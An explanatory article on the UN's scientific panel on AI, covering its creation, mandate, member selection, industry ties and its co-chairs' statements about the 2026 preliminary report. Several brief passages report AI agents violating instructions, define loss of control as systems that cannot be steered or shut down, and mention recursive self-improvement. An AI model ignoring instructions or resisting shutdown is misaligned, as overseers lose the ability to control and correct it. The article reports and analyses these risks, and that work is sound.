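# International scientific panels on advanced AI: how UN-backed assessments are made, what they have found and how far they influence governments

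## What scientific panels on AI are and how the UN came to have one

An international scientific panel on artificial intelligence (AI) is a group of appointed experts who review existing research on what AI can do and its possible benefits and harms, then report their joint assessment to governments. The main one is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), a 40-member United Nations body that the General Assembly created in August 2025. It published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. A separate assessment, the International AI Safety Report, grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England and is produced outside the UN. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs that report and co-chairs the Panel with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. People who write about either one often compare it to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC),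 through which governments have commissioned reviews of climate science since 1988.

### What a scientific assessment is

Such a group produces a scientific assessment, a report for policymakers in which appointed experts weigh other people's research without running new experiments. Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), defines the Panel's task as "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI.

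The question of jobs shows how a panel's assessment differs from original research. Researchers in the United States have found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms. Danish data show effects near zero on employment, hours or wages. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) compares these original findings and concludes that the same technology can produce different outcomes under different institutions.

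That last step is a judgement that a reader can dispute. The American figure covers one narrow age band, while the Danish result, as the Panel reports it, is not limited by age. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarised the early evidence differently, as showing no effect on overall employment but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations, such as writing. If that summary is right, both results could hold within a single country, and institutions need not explain the difference. An assessment adds this kind of weighing to the studies it draws on, and the experts can get it wrong.

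Unlike a regulator, the Panel cannot keep a product off the market or impose a fine. It will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy, according to *Putting humans at the centre* (Lennon and Mohamed, 2026), an article for the UN's news service. The usual formula is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", meaning that the experts inform a decision without recommending which one to take. The other assessment follows the same principle. Its first version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), does not recommend policies for the risks it describes, and leaves governments to judge how much caution an ambiguous risk deserves. The distinction is less clear in practice. When the Panel describes AI systems that reflect little of the world's linguistic and cultural diversity, it adds that "proactive investment is needed", which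 comes close to a recommendation.

Governments negotiate the wording of a political declaration, so the text records what they were willing to agree on. The Bletchley Declaration from the 2023 summit, for example, placed "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI. Governments could accept that phrase without anyone having to show the evidence for it. Members of the Panel, by contrast, serve in a personal capacity and answer for the content themselves. Their preliminary report carries a disclaimer that it represents no government's position and reflects a broad consensus, without requiring any member to endorse every point. The IPCC mixes the two forms, since scientists write its reports and governments approve the summaries.

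### The evidence dilemma

Governments want assessments of AI largely because of a timing problem that Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence of how AI affects society takes time to collect. Governments that act early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

In 2025, for example, several AI companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would give meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. That is much weaker than finding that they would. The most direct proof would be a novice who had succeeded, and nobody would want to wait for that. The companies acted on the weak evidence and released the models with additional safeguards, accepting that these might prove unnecessary. According to Bengio and colleagues, it remains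 hard to assess how far practical obstacles still hold such novices back. A legislature considering whether to make the safeguards compulsory would have faced the same uncertainty, and a law is harder to withdraw than a software filter.

The Panel adopted the term but changed its emphasis slightly. In its version, policymakers need evidence to make consequential decisions, but by the time the evidence exists it may be too late to make them. This wording omits the opposite danger, of regulating too early and badly, so it reads more like a case for haste. The Panel lists ways to get evidence sooner, such as harder tests and the tracking of systems after release, and then calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". An assessment cannot supply the missing evidence, because its writers do no experiments, but they can tell ministers how strong the existing evidence is and where it is thin.

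### Four terms

General-purpose AI means models and systems, such as the chatbot ChatGPT, that can perform a wide variety of tasks or that developers can adapt to do so. Narrow, or task-specific, AI does a particular task, such as playing chess or checking eye scans for damage from diabetes.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the label passes from older models to newer ones.

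An AI agent is a system that plans and acts towards a goal with little human supervision, using tools such as a web browser.

Loss of control, as the Panel defines it, means that people have no reliable way to steer an AI system that acts on its own, to constrain it or to shut it down. Bengio and colleagues define it more narrowly in their glossary, as one or more systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. An agent that ignored a command to stop, but shut down when someone cut its power, would not meet their definition.

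### The Advisory Body, 2023–2024

People had proposed an expert body for AI before the UN took up the idea. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a paper from July 2023, referred to several recent proposals and described a possible Commission on Frontier AI. It suggested that the commission could learn from the IPCC, its counterpart for biodiversity (IPBES) and the scientific panel that studies ozone depletion under the Montreal Protocol.

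The UN's work toward a scientific panel on AI began with the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. A UN plan for digital cooperation had proposed such a group in 2020, but Secretary-General António Guterres did not convene it until 26 October 2023, for a period of twelve months. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, it had 39 members from 33 countries, who came from government, business and civil society and were chosen from more than 2,000 nominations. They delivered an interim report with principles for governing AI in under two months, then spent the following spring and summer on consultations and a final report. Within weeks of the body's convening, in November 2023, governments at Bletchley agreed to support a scientific report of their own.

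The final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), came out in September 2024 and made seven policy recommendations. The advisory body's members endorsed it by what they called a majority consensus. They considered proposing an international AI agency but decided against it for the time being.

The UN advisory body's report *Governing AI for Humanity* rested much of its case on a count of which countries had joined seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, among them the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Bletchley Declaration. Seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none, including 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group but none of the 29 in the Western group. The figure of seven partly reflects the choice of initiatives. One was a statement by ministers of the G7, the club of seven large advanced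 economies, so only G7 members could have joined them all. The count also left out UN agreements. The figure of 118 is harder to dismiss, and it supports the claim that most of the developing world had no part in these particular texts.

The Advisory Body also commissioned a survey. Between 13 and 25 May 2024, 348 AI experts from 68 countries rated their concern that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. About seven in ten were concerned or very concerned overall. On particular dangers the shares who gave those two answers were:

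- 78% for damage to the integrity of information, such as disinformation and impersonation
- 75% for the use of AI by states in armed conflict
- 74% for inequality, including the concentration of wealth and power in few hands
- 72% for malicious use by criminals, terrorists and others outside the state
- 67% for discrimination, particularly against marginalised communities
- 65% for state uses that harm individuals, such as mass surveillance

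Fewer than half felt that way about AI systems taking unintended actions on their own (the category that included loss of control) or about unintended interactions among AI systems.

The organisers drew the sample mostly from their own networks, so the percentages are weak evidence of what AI experts in general think. The answers also varied by region and gender, which the United Nations Advisory Body took as a reason to include a wide range of people when defining shared risks. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* later surveyed 272 experts over several rounds (a Delphi study). They gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years, and judged dangerous capabilities to be among the most severe risks. These results differed from the UN survey's, but the two groups answered different questions, so this does not prove that expert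 opinion changed. Neither kind of poll can replace an assessment, because polls record how worried experts are but not the evidence for their worry. The UN survey's 18-month forecast period ended in November 2025, before the Panel had any members to check the forecast.

The first of the United Nations Advisory Body's seven recommendations was to create an independent international scientific panel. The Advisory Body argued that the volume of information about AI made it hard to tell hype from reality, and that this confusion favoured the large AI companies over policymakers and the public. A panel could narrow the gap in knowledge between the firms with expensive laboratories and everybody else. It would have 30 to 50 members and an initial life of three to five years, and would not necessarily do its own research. It would publish an annual report on capabilities, opportunities, risks and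 uncertainties, a quarterly digest on uses of AI for development, and extra reports whenever a new risk appeared. The Advisory Body listed the IPCC, IPBES, the UN's committee on atomic radiation and the scientific committee on Antarctic research as precedents, but warned that "none is perfectly suited" to AI and that nobody should copy them directly.

### From the Compact to the first meeting, 2024–2026

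Governments took up the proposal the same month, when the General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad political agreement, and its annex on digital technology, the *Global Digital Compact*, on 22 September 2024. In the Compact, governments committed to two of the Advisory Body's seven proposals: the Panel, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and others at which the Panel presents its reports. They did not commit to the proposed global fund, and only asked the Secretary-General to work out voluntary financing options.

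The Compact left the Panel's terms to be negotiated and asked the President of the General Assembly to appoint two diplomats, one from a developed and one from a developing country, to lead the talks. An informal consultation followed on 17 January 2025, and organisations could submit written proposals from 1 to 21 February, according to the United Nations' *Panel y Diálogo sobre Inteligencia Artificial*. By 17 July the draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), had reached its fourth revision. That draft limited the Panel to non-military AI, and the final text kept this limit. The Panel's remit therefore excludes the use of AI by states in armed conflict, which had worried three-quarters of the Advisory Body's experts.

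The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025, eleven months after the Compact, despite considerable disagreement. Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His side wanted governments to keep a loose link to the Panel, while richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. According to Oweke, negotiators could not agree on detailed operating principles and settled for a vague resolution "out of political expediency".

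The General Assembly then voted in February 2026 to appoint 40 people to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Minkara (2026), of the UN's information centre in Washington, says their term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. The Panel held its first meeting on 3 March, with Guterres attending in New York. It says its first in-person meeting was in Madrid in April.

### The main bodies compared

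The table sets the Panel beside the body that proposed it and the two assessments people most often compare it with. The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*. The mandate, however, came from the governments at Bletchley. The IPCC has produced six assessment reports in 37 years, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025).

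| Body | Who commissions it | Who writes | How often it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level Advisory Body on AI | UN Secretary-General | 39 members in a personal capacity | Twice: interim report in 2023, final report in 2024 |
| The Panel | UN General Assembly | 40 members in a personal capacity | Yearly, with short thematic briefs in between |
| International AI Safety Report | UK government, on a mandate from the 2023 Bletchley summit | More than 30 writers under the chair | Roughly yearly: interim version in 2024, full editions in January 2025 and February 2026 |
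| IPCC | Its member governments | Scientists; governments review drafts and approve the summaries | A full assessment every six to seven years |

The last column matters most for AI. The Panel's preliminary report cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, the tasks become three to eight times longer from one annual report to the next, and reports on a cycle as slow as the IPCC's would describe systems long out of use. However, the Council on Foreign Relations article credits the long cycles of the IPCC and IPBES with allowing extensive review of drafts, so that the finished reports stand up to scientific scrutiny. The Panel, by contrast, had just under four months between its first meeting and the release of its preliminary report. Its next annual report is due in time for the second Global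 Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the Panel's *Preliminary Report*.

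## The Panel's mandate and how its members were chosen

Resolution 79/325 sets the Panel's yearly deadline and most of its other constraints. The text is four pages long and also sets up the Global Dialogue, so the UN General Assembly left much about the Panel undecided. It did not set a voting rule for the Panel's members, a procedure for approving its reports or a penalty for an expert who hides a conflict of interest.

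### What the resolution asks for

The Panel's core task is to produce one summary report a year and present it at the Global Dialogue. Before the Panel had any members, the Assembly had already tied the first Dialogue to a 2026 summit in Geneva, which set the deadline for the first report. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel promised an "inaugural annual report" for that meeting, but the members titled what they released in July 2026 a preliminary report.

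The Panel may also write thematic briefs "as it deems necessary", which lets the experts choose their own subjects. The resolution provides for an annual report "including" thematic briefs, which suggests that the briefs are part of the report. The Panel's preliminary report, published by the United Nations, instead treats them as separate papers, in addition to the annual report. That reading suits a field that changes a lot within a year.

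The co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views there, but they are not obliged to act on them. The Panel ends its preliminary report by offering to take on "new tasks as set by Member States", although the resolution has no procedure for setting them. If governments began assigning tasks, they would gain influence over the Panel's agenda that its mandate does not give them.

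Negotiators added the limit to existing research after the first full draft of March 2025, which the International Chamber of Commerce, a business organisation, quoted in its comments on the text (ICC, 2025). Under that draft, the Panel would have assessed AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and impacts, and identified biases in models. By the second revision, in June, the UN General Assembly draft confined the Panel to "synthesizing and analyzing existing research" and no longer included the word "capabilities", although the Panel has since written about capabilities at length.

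Under the rule, the members depend on what other people publish and have no right to demand data from the companies that build AI models. Tony Oweke, the former negotiator for developing countries, points out in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations that industry pays for much AI research, which steers the field towards commercial applications and away from effects on society. Because the Panel relies on this research, its evidence has the same bias whoever its members are.

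Governments also barred the annual report from prescribing policy. They appointed nobody to judge whether a statement breaks this rule, so the Panel decides for itself.

Governments kept the power to end the Panel, which gives them strong leverage over it. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference during its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, about seventeen months before the first members' terms end. The June draft would have required a review, but the final text makes it optional. This is better for the Panel, but its members still have to write their second annual report knowing that the governments reading it may soon vote on the Panel's future.

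### What the military exclusion removes

The ban on military subjects is in the preamble, among the clauses that recall earlier resolutions, and it became stricter with each draft. At first, the June text mentioned only that the Global Digital Compact's commitments concerned the non-military domain. A third revision from the UN General Assembly, also in June, added that the resolution did not cover the development or use of military AI. By July the wording also covered "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", so that neither body could later take up the subject on its own initiative.

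Autonomous weapons and other military applications of AI fall outside the Panel's mandate, so its preliminary report does not address them. The Panel concludes that the mandate also excludes malicious uses of chemical and biological technology "to the extent that they concern" the military domain.

The Panel does cover misuse by people who do not act for a state, and lists it among its evidence gaps. According to the Panel, studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy engineered biological agents, but scientists still poorly understand how large the risk is and under what conditions it could lead to a deliberate pandemic.

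The boundary between military and non-military uses depends on who uses the technology, although a model that helps design a pathogen would give the same help to a terrorist and to an army laboratory. The Panel can assess how much the model helps, but not which governments might want that help. Some cases are hard to classify, such as a government that arms a proxy group or a civilian laboratory with a defence contract, and the resolution has no definition of "military" that would settle them.

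Excluding military AI from the Panel's mandate probably made agreement easier. The exclusion may also matter less than it appears to, because governments keep much of their weapons research secret and a panel confined to existing research would have had limited material to work with. But even the UN's leaders can forget it. When a journalist asked Secretary-General António Guterres about AI weapons in February 2026, he named weaponisation as a major concern, if Citizen Portal's summary of the press conference is accurate, and said the Panel should clarify which technologies exist and how people use them, which it cannot do for military systems.

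### The dispute over government influence

The first draft, from March 2025, would have given the Panel a 20-member expert committee, appointed by the Secretary-General, and a second body of 40, according to Hi-Network's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). The timeline in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* shows that governments went through that draft in at least five readings between 1 April and 12 May. By June they had settled on a single panel of 40, appointed by the General Assembly.

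They disagreed mainly over how much connection governments should have with the experts. Developing countries wanted a loose link that would let governments give the Panel administrative and governance guidance, which richer countries opposed. Developing countries also asked for a larger part in nominating its members. Oweke explains that each side had something to fear, because nobody believes the science if governments interfere too much, and governments ignore the findings if they have no connection with it. He negotiated for one side, but the public statements fit his account. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, Denmark's representative said on behalf of the European Union that the bloc had consistently put the Panel's scientific independence first. Iraq's representative, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, asked that nobody mistake its "considerable flexibility" for a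 retreat from its priorities, above all help with building AI capacity. Both statements are in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

The successive drafts show which clauses moved. The July column is the fourth revision by the UN General Assembly.

| Clause | Second revision, June 2025 | Third revision, June 2025 | Fourth revision, July 2025 | Final text, August 2025 |
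|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of conflicts of interest | Encouraged | Required | Required | Required |
| Nominations by governments | Due consideration | Due consideration | Not mentioned | Due consideration |
| Members of one nationality | No limit | Two at most | No limit | Two at most |
| Members of one affiliation | No limit | No limit | Two at most | Two at most |
| Updates to the General Assembly | Once a year | Up to twice a year | Up to twice a year | Up to twice a year |

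The clause on government nominations was removed in July and restored in August. Its return looks like a concession to developing countries, which had asked for a larger say in nominations, though the drafts do not show who requested which change. Any concession was small, because the Secretary-General had to consider governments' candidates but could reject them all.

The richer countries got their way on guidance. Unlike the climate and biodiversity panels, the AI Panel has no plenary, a body of all member governments that decides the rules of procedure. Governments had not settled how the Panel would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion. At the appointment vote in February 2026, Britain's representative urged the new members to agree on these matters among themselves and publish what they decided.

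### From 2,600 applications to 40 names

Selection began with an open call that ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. Applicants filled in an online form and emailed a CV of no more than three pages, both in English. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* sought expertise in AI itself, in its applications in fields such as health and engineering, and in related subjects such as ethics, economics and law. The post is unpaid, which probably favours people whose employers let them do the work on salaried time. Senior academics and staff of large companies are more likely to have that arrangement than researchers at small organisations.

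Individuals could apply directly, without their government's support, but some still faced national screening. In Algeria, the University of Setif told researchers in its *Call for Applications* to send their files to their home institution by 20 October for a "national validation step" before applying to the UN.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, or about 65 for each seat. Three UN bodies then reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the educational and scientific agency UNESCO, and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Guterres, in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, called this an independent review. It was independent of governments and companies, but hardly of the UN. Governments had kept UN staff off the Panel, but they left the first screening of candidates to the UN. Oweke reports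 that governments wanted to insulate the Panel from the UN system as well, because UN agencies compete for money and for mandates on AI.

Guterres sent the General Assembly his list of 40 names for 40 seats on 4 February 2026. Governments could accept or refuse the list but had no other candidates to choose from. The United States objected that the UN was exceeding its mandate and asked for a recorded vote, which the Assembly held on 12 February. The vote was 117 in favour and 2 against, the United States and Paraguay, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to an Associated Press report in The Republic.

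The majority was lopsided, but by those figures 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not record a vote. The American position had also hardened, or at least become more visible, since the Assembly created the Panel in August 2025. At that meeting, the United States demanded a vote on a different resolution but let the resolution creating the Panel pass without one.

Ukraine abstained because of one expert, whom Russia had nominated. Its representative supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about him, citing close links to Russian institutions and a role managing a large state-owned bank. All 40 names were put to a single vote, so Ukraine could not vote against him alone. Mexico's representative praised the balance of the list but also regretted that it was voted on as a whole.

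### The 40 members measured against the rules

The Secretary-General had to choose members for "outstanding expertise" and an interdisciplinary perspective, with a balance of regions and genders. He could choose no more than two people with the same nationality or affiliation, and no UN employees. The panel has 19 women and 21 men. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and 34 other countries have one. The short profiles in the United Nations' *Panel Members* list no more than two members from any institution, with two each from Princeton University and ETH Zurich.

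Regional balance is harder to judge because nobody defined it. The table groups members by nationality into the UN's five regional groups, with Türkiye and Israel in the Western group, as in UN elections. The last column counts them by where they work.

| Regional group | Countries in the group | Panel members | Members working mainly in Western-group countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 15 | 15 |
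| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 10 | 1 |
| Africa | 54 | 8 | 4 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 4 | 1 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 3 | 1 |

The Western group makes up 15% of the UN's member states but has well over a third of the Panel's seats by nationality. Counted by where members work, it has at least 22 of the 40 seats. Half of the African members hold their main post at a university in Europe or North America, including Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal at Princeton and Rita Orji of Nigeria at Dalhousie University in Canada. Two members are listed as American, and at least five others work mainly in the United States.

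Some African members who work abroad keep professional ties at home. Tegawendé Bissyandé, a professor in Luxembourg, co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. But developing countries had asked for people who know what AI is like where computing power is scarce, and nationality does not reliably show that. Joyce Nakatumba Nabende fits that request more directly, because she heads an AI centre at Makerere University in Uganda.

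Roughly 30 of the Panel's 40 members are computer scientists, data scientists or AI engineers, a narrower mix than the word "interdisciplinary" suggests. The exceptions include Maria Ressa, a journalist, Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher, Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's rights online, and Bilal Mateen, who trained as a physician. The profiles identify only one economist, Leslie Teo of Singapore, although the Panel has to assess AI's effects on jobs and growth. No profile mentions biosecurity. These gaps in the membership don't prove that the reports have gaps, because the profiles are only two or three sentences long and the Panel may consult outside experts informally.

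Governments barred UN employees from the Panel, but not government employees or advisers. This left governments an informal way to influence the Panel, which the argument over formal channels did not remove. Yutaka Matsuo chairs the expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. Andrei Neznamov, the member Ukraine objected to, chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. People in such posts know how governments use evidence, but they also have a good deal to lose by embarrassing the governments they advise.

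### Independence from industry

Governments argued about their own influence over the Panel, but according to Oweke they widely agreed that it needed protection from large technology companies. Four members nevertheless hold their main jobs at large American technology companies. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce. The rules allow up to two members per affiliation, but these four work for different firms, and no rule limits the total number from industry.

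The figure of four also undercounts members' commercial ties. Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, the bank Ukraine was referring to, and is responsible for what the bank calls human-centric AI. Román Orús co-founded Multiverse Computing and is its chief scientific officer. Tuka Alhanai is a founding partner of a firm that sells AI services.

The European Commission set a stricter rule for the scientific panel that helps enforce the EU's AI Act, requiring its experts to be independent of any AI provider. According to a notice from Malta's digital authority, the MDIA, they cannot have an employment relationship or contract with a provider when they apply or at any time during their term. Barral and Nickel could not serve under such a rule, and several colleagues would have had to resign from a position first. However, the European experts warn a regulator about particular products,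 so a conflict of interest could do more direct damage there. Company researchers also know things about frontier models that outsiders do not, and a panel without them might misread the evidence.

Under the resolution, candidates must disclose in their nomination any financial, professional or personal interests that may affect their impartiality, and members must continue to do so for as long as they serve. The Assembly did not require anyone to publish the disclosures, nor did it specify what should happen after one is made.

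Panel members are UN "experts on mission", a category for people who carry out tasks for the organisation without being its staff. They sign a declaration that they will neither seek nor accept instructions from any government or other outside source. They also have legal immunity for their official acts, which continues after they leave the Panel. This immunity may matter more than the declaration to a member whose own government dislikes a finding. But according to the commentary on the rules, the Secretary-General can only "seek to ensure" that states respect these rights.

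The United Nations' *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (2002) also bar an expert from helping to manage a company, or holding a financial stake in it, if the expert or the company could benefit because of the expert's UN position. Anyone in that situation must dispose of the stake or formally withdraw from the matter. The Secretary-General decides whether a conflict exists, after consulting whoever appointed the expert, and may ask for a financial statement, which is kept confidential.

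These rules forbid members to take orders from an employer or profit from the post. They do little about a researcher who has spent ten years at a company and sincerely shares its view of which risks matter. Because the process is confidential, outsiders cannot check whether any member has ever withdrawn from part of the Panel's work.

In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) say they found no published declarations of individual members' interests. They call for a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules for recusal. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues stress that they have no evidence of capture. They go too far in suggesting that none of the Panel's documents deals with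 independence from industry or states, because the regulations for experts on mission include a duty to withdraw. Their demand for openness is better supported, as one passage of the Panel's preliminary report illustrates.

The Panel names Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Sberbank's GigaChat among the notable open-source models. Its members include employees of Meta, Google DeepMind and Sberbank, as well as Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud business. The Panel also cites a trade-press article on the diagnostic accuracy of a health assistant built on GigaChat. The passage on open-source AI is reasonable, since the Panel also names competitors' models and warns that developers cannot recall a model after releasing it. But the Panel has not published who drafted the passage or whether members with an interest in those products recused themselves.

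## The co-chairs, the secretariat and the funders

Under resolution 79/325, the Panel's 40 experts elect two co-chairs from among themselves, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They may add up to three vice-chairs, and should take regional and gender balance into account. The UN General Assembly draft of June 2025 already had this rule and governments did not change it afterwards, so it was probably one of the less contested parts of the text. The members elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs at their first meeting. The preliminary report names no vice-chairs.

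The only explicit duty governments gave the co-chairs was to update the UN General Assembly, and their other duties have developed through practice. According to the preliminary report, they facilitated more than 60 online meetings and a three-day in-person meeting in about three months. They have little formal power over the text. Volunteers from the Panel's seven working groups make urgent editing decisions, and Bengio has said that nobody can veto the majority view. But the co-chairs have a much larger public role than the other 38 members, because they brief governments and answer reporters' questions.

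Bengio won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and the United Nations describes him as the world's most cited computer scientist. He founded Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. Ressa co-founded the Philippine news site Rappler and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. She focuses on how manipulated information affects societies, which she has experienced first-hand. She told the Assembly that she used to receive an average of 90 hate messages an hour, that legal attacks followed, and that her government was "no longer trying to jail me".

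### The Assembly briefing of 19 June 2026

Bengio and Ressa briefed the General Assembly twelve days before the report came out, in a meeting that lasted nearly three hours. The record of the meeting, the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), is a software-generated transcript that may contain errors.

Ressa, who spoke first, said that scientists from different countries had found it remarkably easy to agree on most issues, and that the result was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She reasoned that 40 people who must agree settle near the centre, so the most alarming claims need the most evidence and negotiation. That may be true, but compromise can also remove hopeful claims. Ressa said that the members' debate ranged from risks to opportunities, and that those from developing countries had pressed for the opportunities. Some members may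 therefore be less worried than the text suggests, in which case it is closer to the midpoint of the members' concern than to the floor.

Bengio warned that a report written so quickly could not be comprehensive, and said the Panel might later set up a way to consult outside experts.

Governments then asked the Panel for incompatible things. China wanted recommendations that were "practical, effective, and actionable", and the bloc of developing countries asked which concrete recommendations the Panel was considering. India, a member of that bloc, warned against policy prescription and wanted equal attention to how developing countries could benefit from AI. France urged the experts not to be afraid to sound the alarm, while South Korea asked for governance driven by evidence, not fear.

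Bengio answered that the Panel makes no recommendations, because politics would otherwise soon take over its work. A few minutes later Ressa said, "So we recommend, but you must create and implement policies". She may have misspoken, since she had just told delegates that recommending policy was their job. The European Union and Britain both asked how the Panel would stay within its mandate when telling governments that a finding required action. Bengio replied that members had kept this limit in mind throughout, but he gave no criterion for deciding when a statement would exceed it.

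The EU also asked about conflicts of interest, given that many members have ties to technology companies. Ressa replied that the panel has continuing disclosures, confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on who can attend meetings or see documents. She said that when someone worries about undue influence, members raise it and are "very transparent about it among the panel". This transparency helps the members, but governments and readers outside the panel still have to trust that it happens.

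### What the co-chairs said and what the report says

The co-chairs presented the report to reporters on 1 July, and the United Nations (2026) issued a press release quoting both of them. The table compares some of their statements that day with the report's wording. The briefing remarks come from an automatic transcript by the United Nations.

| Subject | Co-chair's statement | The report's wording |
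|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Bengio, press release: science "cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as capabilities increase | The gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" |
| Control | Ressa, briefing: no expert can promise that the most advanced systems will do what people instruct | "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" |
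| Pace | Ressa, briefing: "The pace is not slowing. It is accelerating." | Progress is "rapid, and in some areas accelerating" |
| Benefits | Ressa, press release: on the present trajectory, humanity "will fail to realize the gains" | Gains "are not automatic" and need good governance |
| Agreement | Ressa, briefing: the report is "the minimum we all agree on" | "no member is expected to endorse every single point" |

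Bengio and the report both say that science can offer no guarantee, Bengio about catastrophe and the report about control. A failure of control can be minor, since an agent that violates an instruction might only delete a file it was told to keep. According to the report, evidence of agents violating instructions is already accumulating, whereas nobody has observed an AI catastrophe. The lack of a guarantee against catastrophe is also little indication of how likely one is, because science could not give that guarantee for nuclear power or laboratory work on viruses either.

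The report also says that a catastrophe may happen, which is consistent with Bengio's statement that nobody can guarantee it won't. But the report attributes the danger to a gap between what AI can do and how well people manage the risk, which governments and companies could narrow. Bengio attributes it to AI acting "on its own" or to malicious users, and doesn't mention the people who build and supervise the systems.

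Ressa departed further from the text. Where it says that the benefits need good governance, she predicted that humanity will miss them if nothing changes, and she added that the risks to "our species" are too high. The executive summary contains neither claim. Her remark about pace has more support, because elsewhere in the report the Panel says without qualification that measurements show accelerating capabilities. Her description of the report as a minimum that everyone shares contradicts its disclaimer.

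News readers saw the co-chairs' wording rather than the report's. *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), a story by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted Bengio's sentence on catastrophic harm in full, followed by Ressa's warning about the risks. The press release made this likely, because it quotes four people (the co-chairs, Secretary-General António Guterres and a senior UN official) but not the report itself. A reporter on a deadline would have had to open the report to find its more careful wording.

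### Whether famous chairs help

The argument for prominent chairs is that people listen to them. Reporters from Reuters, AFP, Al Jazeera and several national broadcasters questioned Bengio and Ressa at the launch, and two little-known specialists would probably not have drawn the same interest. Ressa made a similar argument, telling the reporters that careful, hedged warnings are quiet by nature and that quiet "loses to loud" in the way information now spreads.

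The chairs' fame also gets them into meetings that the report alone would not reach. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) includes a photograph of Bengio at the Security Council's meeting on AI and international security on 23 September 2026. The caption identifies him as co-chair of the Panel. Because the Panel's mandate excludes military AI, a co-chair has no collective finding to draw on when the discussion turns to weapons, and can offer only a personal view.

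The objection is that listeners cannot easily tell the Panel's view from a co-chair's own. When Russia asked in June about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, Bengio said that the report dealt with it "very briefly". At the July launch a reporter asked how urgent the situation was, and Bengio spent much of his answer on that scenario. He said that some people in companies think it might be as close as 18 months to two years away, but that he did not know. His answer gave the scenario far more prominence than the Panel had.

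The co-chairs also came close to making recommendations, despite the ban on them. Bengio defended the ban by separating truth from preferences, and said that mixing the two distorts the truth. He pointed to the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries. But he also said that he and Ressa are both active in policy debates outside the UN. When a reporter from Rappler, the site Ressa co-founded, asked how to improve the evidence, Bengio joked that the reporter wanted a recommendation, then said that more money for independent research would help. Ressa listed changes that would make a difference, including independent access to AI systems and standard reporting on their environmental effects.

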